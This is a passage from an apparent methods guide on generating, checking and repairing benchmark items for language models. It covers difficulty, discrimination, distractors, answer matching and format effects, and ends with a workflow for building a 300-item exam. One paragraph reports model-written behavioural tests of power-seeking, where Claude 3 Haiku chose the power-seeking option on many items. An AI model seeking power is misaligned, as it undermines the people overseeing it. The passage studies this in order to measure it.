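
In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues study test items that a model wrote with little human help. GPT-4o wrote items in Polish for TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, using real TIMSS items as examples. The researchers corrected obvious errors and removed repeats but didn't otherwise edit the items. In autumn 2024, about 1,200 Polish fourth-graders answered them alongside real TIMSS items. The table gives the number of items with each problem.

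| Problem | Mathematics: TIMSS (47 items) | Mathematics: GPT-4o (48) | Science: TIMSS (48) | Science: GPT-4o (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative discrimination | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Low discrimination | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Too easy | 1 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Too hard | 1 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| A distractor that few students chose | 14 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Any problem, including others not listed | 18 | 23 | 19 | 32 |

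GPT-4o's main weakness was matching difficulty to the pupils. About a third of its items were too easy or too hard for them, compared with about one in twenty TIMSS items. Whether items were too easy or too hard depended on the format. In mathematics, 7 of its 25 multiple-choice items were too easy, while in science, 9 of the 16 items that asked pupils to write an answer were too hard. Asking for "more challenging" items didn't reliably produce harder ones. Having teachers choose the items helped in science but not in mathematics. In science, only 1 of the 16 items they chose was too hard, compared with 12 of the other 32.

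About 10% of the generated items were close duplicates, and some overlaps remained after the removal of repeats. Two mathematics items in the trial, for example, required the area of an 8 cm by 5 cm rectangle. Pupils who solved one were more likely to solve the other than their general ability would predict. Such pairs can inflate discrimination figures, because each item correlates with its near-copy in the rest of the exam.

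Even so, the two sets of items measured nearly the same thing. After allowing for measurement error, Muszyński and colleagues estimated that pupils' ability on GPT-4o's items correlated with their ability on TIMSS items at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. This is a demanding comparison, because TIMSS items go through years of development and testing. Someone building a similar test could reasonably use a model to write first drafts and have people select items of suitable difficulty.

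In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion, but their data don't support it. GPT-4o wrote 22 multiple-choice questions for a university course, and 45 students answered them. All the students gave the same answer to five questions, which left 17. Wróblewska and colleagues report strong discrimination, with an average parameter of 0.75, and say this supports the claim that LLM-written questions can match human-written ones, but they had no human-written test for comparison.

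The researchers' own list of the 17 values includes 10 negative ones and averages about −0.13. The signs may not mean much either, because the statistical model fitted a single trait to both the exam answers and the students' star ratings of the same questions. That trait may largely reflect how generously a student awards stars. To measure discrimination, the researchers would have to analyse the exam answers alone.

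### Why results from students may not carry over to models

A question that separates strong students from weak ones won't necessarily separate language models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* had 42 models answer 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams, with four prompts each, and calculated how well each question separated the models. Among questions at the same exam level, the correlation between how well a question separated models and how well it separated students was only 0.231 (95% interval 0.168 to 0.300).

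Measurement error in both sets of values will have weakened that correlation, so the true link may be stronger. But the models' wrong answers also suggest a real difference, because weak models and weak students seem to go wrong for different reasons. The distractors that attracted many models were often popular with students (a correlation of 0.315), but there was almost no correlation between which distractors attracted the weaker models and which attracted the weaker students (0.086).

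Asking models to imitate students doesn't solve the problem. Three of the four prompts told the model to answer as a test-taker of low, medium or high proficiency. Only 8 of the 42 models had scores that rose with the assigned proficiency, and the average gap between the high and low roles was 0.56 percentage points.

Testing an exam on students is still useful for finding wrong answer keys and confusing questions, since these can harm an item whether students or models answer it. But to measure how difficult an item is and how well it tells models apart, an exam builder needs results from the models that will take the exam.

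### Should a new exam reproduce an old ranking?

A common way to judge a new exam is to check whether it ranks models in the same order as an established one. Zheng and colleagues did this for BenchBench with Kendall's tau and found that agreement varied sharply among the nine exam variants. The ranking of the answerers was stable across exam-writing models in some variants but depended heavily on the writer in others. They treat an unstable ranking as a warning sign because it often occurred with low discrimination or many discarded items.

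The two exams' rankings have to agree quite closely before the agreement means much. With ten models, two unrelated rankings have about a one in twenty chance of producing a Kendall's tau above 0.5 or below -0.5. Models with nearly equal scores can also swap places by chance, even if both exams measure the same skill.

The choice of reference ranking also matters. Zheng and colleagues say they derive theirs either from the original human-made benchmark or from the combined results of the generated exams. Agreement with the original benchmark suggests that the new exam measures something similar, but agreement with the other generated exams could instead reflect a bias that all the writers share. If the combined results include the exam being judged, that exam is also being compared partly with itself.

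Even perfect agreement with a human-made benchmark is ambiguous. An exam that copied the old questions and changed only the names would probably reproduce the benchmark's ranking but add no information. That ranking may also be wrong, for example because some models saw the questions in training. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from chance, bad questions, self-bias or a real difference that the old exam missed.

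A builder can at least find out how much of the disagreement is due to chance. The first step is to split each exam's items randomly into halves and correlate the models' scores on the two. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the whole exam is about 2r/(1 + r). The correlation between the two exams, corrected for their limited reliability, is then

corrected correlation = correlation between the exams / √(reliability of exam 1 × reliability of exam 2)

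Suppose the models' scores on a human-written and a model-written exam correlate at 0.60, and the exams' reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70. The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.60/√0.56, or about 0.80, so much of the apparent disagreement is noise. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.63, and noise would not explain why the exams rank the models differently. The builder could then look at the items that moved particular models up or down, and check whether a third exam by another author gives the same result.

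*AutoBencher* (2024), an early system for building benchmarks automatically, deliberately searched for topics on which models would rank differently than on existing tests. In AutoBencher's human study, Claude 3 Opus was expected to place first in economics but placed fifth in both of the new rankings. In history, it placed first in one new ranking and third in the other. A surprising ranking is more credible when a second set of results matches it, as happened in economics.

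### Behavioural questions without a right answer

Some tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it knows. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write many questions of this kind. One of their datasets has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as whether a model seeks power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. Each question has a key that marks the option showing the behaviour, not a correct answer, and the score is the share of answers that match the key. Some keys mark the wrong option, so anyone building a test from these questions has to check them.

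Human-written and model-written questions in the same category can give very different results. In 2024, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. Quality ratings did not reveal a problem with the model-written questions. A language model gave them an average of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones.

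Much of the gap seems to have come from the topics. When a newer model rewrote the questions, the gap shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only after the prompts included topics taken from the human-written questions. The newer model may have helped too. To compare human and model authors on a behavioural test, a builder should therefore give both the same list of topics before they start writing.

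## Repairing an exam by changing its options or its format

If an exam contains cues or separates models poorly, its builder can replace the distractors, add more options, or remove the options and ask for free answers. All three repairs usually lower scores, but that doesn't necessarily mean the exam has improved, because scores also fall when a question ends up with a second right answer.

### New distractors written by a model

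Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU, by removing 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly and adding questions from three other sources. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote six more distractors for each question, raising the number of options from four to ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for distractors that might be right, and experts deleted those that were. In the finished benchmark, 17% of the 12,032 questions have fewer than ten options. The average across all questions is 9.47 options, so those with fewer than ten lack about three each, which suggests that bad distractors tended to occur together in the same questions.

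The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from 1 point on MMLU to 9 points on MMLU-Pro, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the new benchmark separates models better. But the questions changed along with the options. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the distractors, and it may have been more likely than other models to choose them. Wang and colleagues found that writing them gave it no advantage, but that doesn't rule out a disadvantage.

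Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker, their program for finding flaws, on MMLU-Pro and on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag:

| Repair | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Mean accuracy of ten models | 79% | 63% |
| | Items with implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| | Items with more than one right answer | 10% | 22% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Mean accuracy of ten models | 78% | 84% |
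| | Items with more than one right answer | 18% | 4% |
| | Items with options of unequal length | 52% | 43% |
| | Items with options that don't fit the stem grammatically | 68% | 79% |

BenchMarker's judges make many mistakes, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

Only a small part of MMLU-Pro's 16-point drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If models guess at random when they don't know the answer, those that score 79% with four options know 72% of the answers and would score about 75% with ten. The extra items with two right answers could account for another 4 or 5 points if models split evenly between the two. Harder questions and more tempting distractors probably explain most of the rest.

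One of the faulty MMLU-Pro items asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and the new distractors include "does not change", which means the same thing. Suppose that 80% of strong models and 40% of weak ones can work out the answer, and the others guess among the ten options. With one right answer, 82% of the strong models and 46% of the weak ones score the point. If there are two right answers and half of the models that work it out choose the unkeyed one, those figures fall to 42% and 26%. The item looks much harder, but the gap between strong and weak models shrinks from 36 points to 16. On a panel that is half strong and half weak, the item's discrimination falls from about 0.38 to 0.17. Discrimination could become negative if the strong models tend to choose "does not change".

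To catch items with a second right answer, a builder can have a person reread every new distractor that two or more of the strongest models choose. The builder can't identify these items from the scores alone, because a good distractor and a second right answer both lower p.

New distractors can also add cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to find the key from the options alone. It got 39% right on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. After correction for guessing, the share of items it solved this way rose from 19% on MMLU to 34% on MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that people wrote the original options and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new ones. A classifier that can tell the two apart can discard the six additions and choose among the original four. A builder can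 reduce this risk by having one model reword all the options of an item, including the key, without telling it which is right.

### Repair by filtering

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* created GoldenSwag solely by removing items from HellaSwag. It removed items with bad grammar, nonsensical text, doubtful answer keys, several good endings, or options that differed too much in length. It also removed every item that at least seven of ten models could answer without the context. This left 1,525 of the 10,042 items, or 15.2%. Small models scored lower on the filtered exam than on the original and large models scored higher, so the filtered exam separated the two groups more clearly.

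Filtering can make a fault more common among the items that remain without adding it to any item, as happened with grammatical mismatches. It can also create a cue. After filtering, small models that saw only the endings picked the right one less often than chance, because the filter had removed the items on which that approach worked. Ruling out the most natural-sounding ending could therefore improve a score. Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier identified the correct ending from the endings alone in 93% of GoldenSwag items, compared with 87% in HellaSwag. The filter had tested for cues that ten untrained models used, and other cues remained.

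Filtering this strict also discards so many items that, at GoldenSwag's survival rate, a builder would have to write almost 2,000 to keep 300. Correcting faulty items changes an exam less. The ten models averaged 81% on MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with corrected keys, up from 79% on the original, and the overall rate of writing flaws measured by BenchMarker stayed at 12%.

### More options

Adding options makes guessing less likely to succeed, but the first few added options bring most of the benefit. The last column applies the earlier Fisher information formula to a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

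| Options | Score from pure guessing | Score of a model that knows 60% | Information, compared with a free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 64% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 60.4% | 98% |

These figures assume that every distractor attracts some of the guesses. If four of the ten options attract no guesses, the item works like one with six options.

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) tests the effect of changing only the options. Each Turkish exam question kept its stem and its five original options, and a language model added five options borrowed from other questions on the same subject. On 981 questions that gpt-6-astra answered in both versions, its score fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. Fewer lucky guesses would explain less than 1 point of that drop. The model chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 questions that it got right with five options but wrong with ten.

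The score fell by 24.4 points on questions with a negative stem and by 5.9 points on the others. A question that asks which animal is not a mammal, for example, has two right answers if "trout" is added as a borrowed option. The published figures imply that questions with negative stems made up about a quarter of the total but caused more than half of the drop. Reviewers also checked a sample of 200 questions. One set of their records lists 47 questions with more than one right answer, and another lists 31, of which 25 were unresolved. The share of such questions is probably similar to the 22% that BenchMarker found in MMLU-Pro.

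The order and labels of the options also changed, so the added options may not account for the whole drop in scores. Bayram concludes that the lower scores are not evidence of better measurement, and the results support that. Because only one model answered both versions, the results also can't show whether the exam became better or worse at telling models apart. Part of the problem was that the selecting model had to pick five additions even when all the candidates were weak. Letting the number of options vary from item to item is safer.

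How far can a builder go? Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences. They used 30 misspelled sentences and tested each 1,000 times at every list length, with newly drawn distractors in a new order. With distractors of every difficulty level, the results were:

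| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Share of answers in the first 20 places (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 16% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 8% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 71% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 64% |

The range of scores grew from 18 points to 72, and A.X-4.0 overtook HyperCLOVA. Guessing can't explain this, because it adds little to scores this high. A long list magnifies small error rates. A model that wrongly flags 1% of correct sentences has a 3% chance of flagging at least one of 3 distractors, and a 63% chance with 99. This difference in reliability is real, and it depends on how confusable the distractors are. With only easy distractors, three of the models stayed above 95% at 100 options.

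The last column shows that HyperCLOVA and EXAONE chose a sentence from the first 20 places in most of their answers, although only about 20% of the misspelled sentences were there. They seem to have defaulted to the start of the list because they couldn't handle all of it. Their low scores therefore partly measure a bias towards early positions. Shuffling can't remove this bias, but it does prevent it from favouring particular questions.

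Lee and Son also added irrelevant text to the prompts to test whether prompt length was the problem. They conclude that having to compare so many candidates matters more than length. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and A.X-4.0 fit that conclusion, since their scores at 100 options varied by at most 6 points depending on the type and position of the padding. HyperCLOVA's scores varied by 47 points with the easy distractors, so the extra text clearly mattered for that model.

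Spelling questions suit long lists of options because a program can check each distractor. Knowledge questions rarely allow this. BenchMarker's figures for MMLU-Pro imply a roughly 2% chance that any one new distractor is also a right answer. At that rate, adding six distractors would give about 11% of items more than one right answer, and adding 96 would do so for about 86%. Ten options are therefore a sensible upper limit for most exams, and only if someone has checked each one.

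### Removing the options

Answer matching avoids distractors. The model being tested sees only the stem and writes a short answer. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The matcher doesn't have to solve the problem, so its task is easier than grading without a reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues tested this first on difficult problems from MATH, where a program can check free-form answers. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the program about which problems Qwen2.5-7B could solve. Scott's π corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two sets of marks are identical.

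| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Asking whether each option is right, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option whose text the model finds most probable | 0.07 |

Most of the disagreements behind the 0.26 were problems that the model got right with options and wrong without them. The figure is low because the two formats measured different things, not because multiple choice was marked badly. It doesn't count against an exam meant to test whether a model can recognise a right answer.

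For questions with answers in words, people graded 800 responses from four models on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Rankings changed when 17 models answered without options. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best model reached only 60%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's would score closer to 100%.

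Matching cost no more than multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when they were given options, often because they solved the problem first and then went through the list when their answer wasn't on it.

A bigger problem is that many questions don't work without their options. One example in *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asks which option best describes a renewable energy source. The key is "solar", but without the options, "wind" is just as good. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics. A converted exam can therefore rank models differently partly because it has a different mix of subjects.

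Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) discarded even more items in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, where they wanted questions that would work as multiple choice, true-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Of 80,694 items from six benchmarks, 38% passed the first screening and 15% survived the rewriting and review. The screening rejected stems such as "which of the following is incorrect" and options such as "all of the above". Negative stems therefore cause problems whether a builder adds options or removes them, so it makes sense to rewrite them first.

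With free answers, the scores also depend on the matcher. Chandak and colleagues got nearly the same rankings from three different matchers and saw no sign that a matcher favoured its own answers. But they didn't test responses designed to fool the matcher, such as ones that give several answers at once. A builder can tell the matcher to reject any response with more than one answer, and have people mark a sample. Liu and colleagues used a majority vote of three judges and found 95% agreement with human marks on 200 responses.

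Converting questions to another format may change what knowledge they test. In Liu and colleagues' test set, GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 48% of the items as multiple choice, 63% as true-false, 25% as fill-in-the-blank and 27% as open questions. Guessing explains the high true-false score, since a model that knew about 25% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 63%. The multiple-choice score is still at least 30% after correcting for guessing, so the options helped in other ways too.

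The averages don't show how often a model solves an item in one format but fails it in another. GLM4-9B solved only 12% of the items in all four formats, about half as many as it solved as fill-in-the-blank. Some of this inconsistency comes from the rewriting, because human reviewers found that about 8% of the rewrites didn't preserve the answer. But much of it probably means that a small model's success on an item depends on the question's format. The larger GLM4-32B solved 26% in all four formats.

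Format can also move scores in either direction. Lee and colleagues gave 22 open models the same items in two formats. In the first, the prompt listed lettered options and the model chose a letter. In the second, the prompt gave only the stem, and a program calculated which option's text was most probable under the model. Lettered options raised the average score by 36 points on the harder ARC questions and lowered it by 36 points on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues explain that many science questions make sense only with their options, while HellaSwag items call for a natural continuation, which language models learn to predict. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. So a builder can't assume that a change of format lowers every score by a similar amount, and models can be compared fairly only if they all answered in the same format.

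Neither project reports how well its exam tells models apart. Free answers separated the models more clearly in Suzgun and colleagues' news test, but anyone building an exam has to measure whether that holds for theirs.

### An order of work for a 300-item exam

A builder should run the checks before making repairs, because a wrong answer key can look like a weakness in the options. If losses are similar to BenchBench's, the builder needs to start with about 340 items.

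1. **Check the keys.** Two models from families other than the writer's answer every item, and a person settles each disagreement. The person also checks 60 random items on which everyone agreed. If none of the 60 is wrong, the error rate among such items is probably below 5%.
2. **Shuffle the options** with a program and record the seed.
3. **Run the cue tests.** Score the longest-option rule and the choices-only test. With 300 four-option items, luck alone will usually put either score between 20% and 30%.
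4. **Run the panel** and calculate p and discrimination for every item.
5. **Repair the items that failed.** Rewrite negative stems first. Then change one thing at a time, keep the old version, and have a person confirm that each new distractor is wrong.
6. **Rerun the panel on the whole exam**, including the items that haven't changed. Their scores show how much the results vary from one run to the next.
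7. **Compare discrimination by format**, before and after. Correlate both versions of a repaired item with the score on the unchanged items, so that the yardstick stays the same.

If an item's p falls and its discrimination rises, the repair has probably worked. If both fall, a reviewer should check for a second right answer and restore the old version if there is one. Results for single items are noisy, so this comparison is mainly useful for groups of items. With ten answerers and 60 repaired items, a change of less than about 0.1 in average discrimination could easily be due to chance.

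The builder should publish every model's answer to every item, if the exam doesn't have to stay secret, so that others can recalculate the results. The summary should include these figures:

| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Items | Number written, removed and kept in each format, with the reasons for removal |
| Keys | Share that a person checked, and the error rate found |
| Cues | Keys at each letter, and scores on the longest-option and choices-only tests, each beside chance |
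| Difficulty and discrimination | Averages for each format, and how they treat items that every model answered correctly |
| Panel | Model versions, dates and prompts |
| Repairs | Number of items changed, and each model's score before and after |
| Marking | Share of items that a model marked, which model it was, and its agreement with people |
| Writer | Name of the writer model, and its family's corrected gap on its own items |
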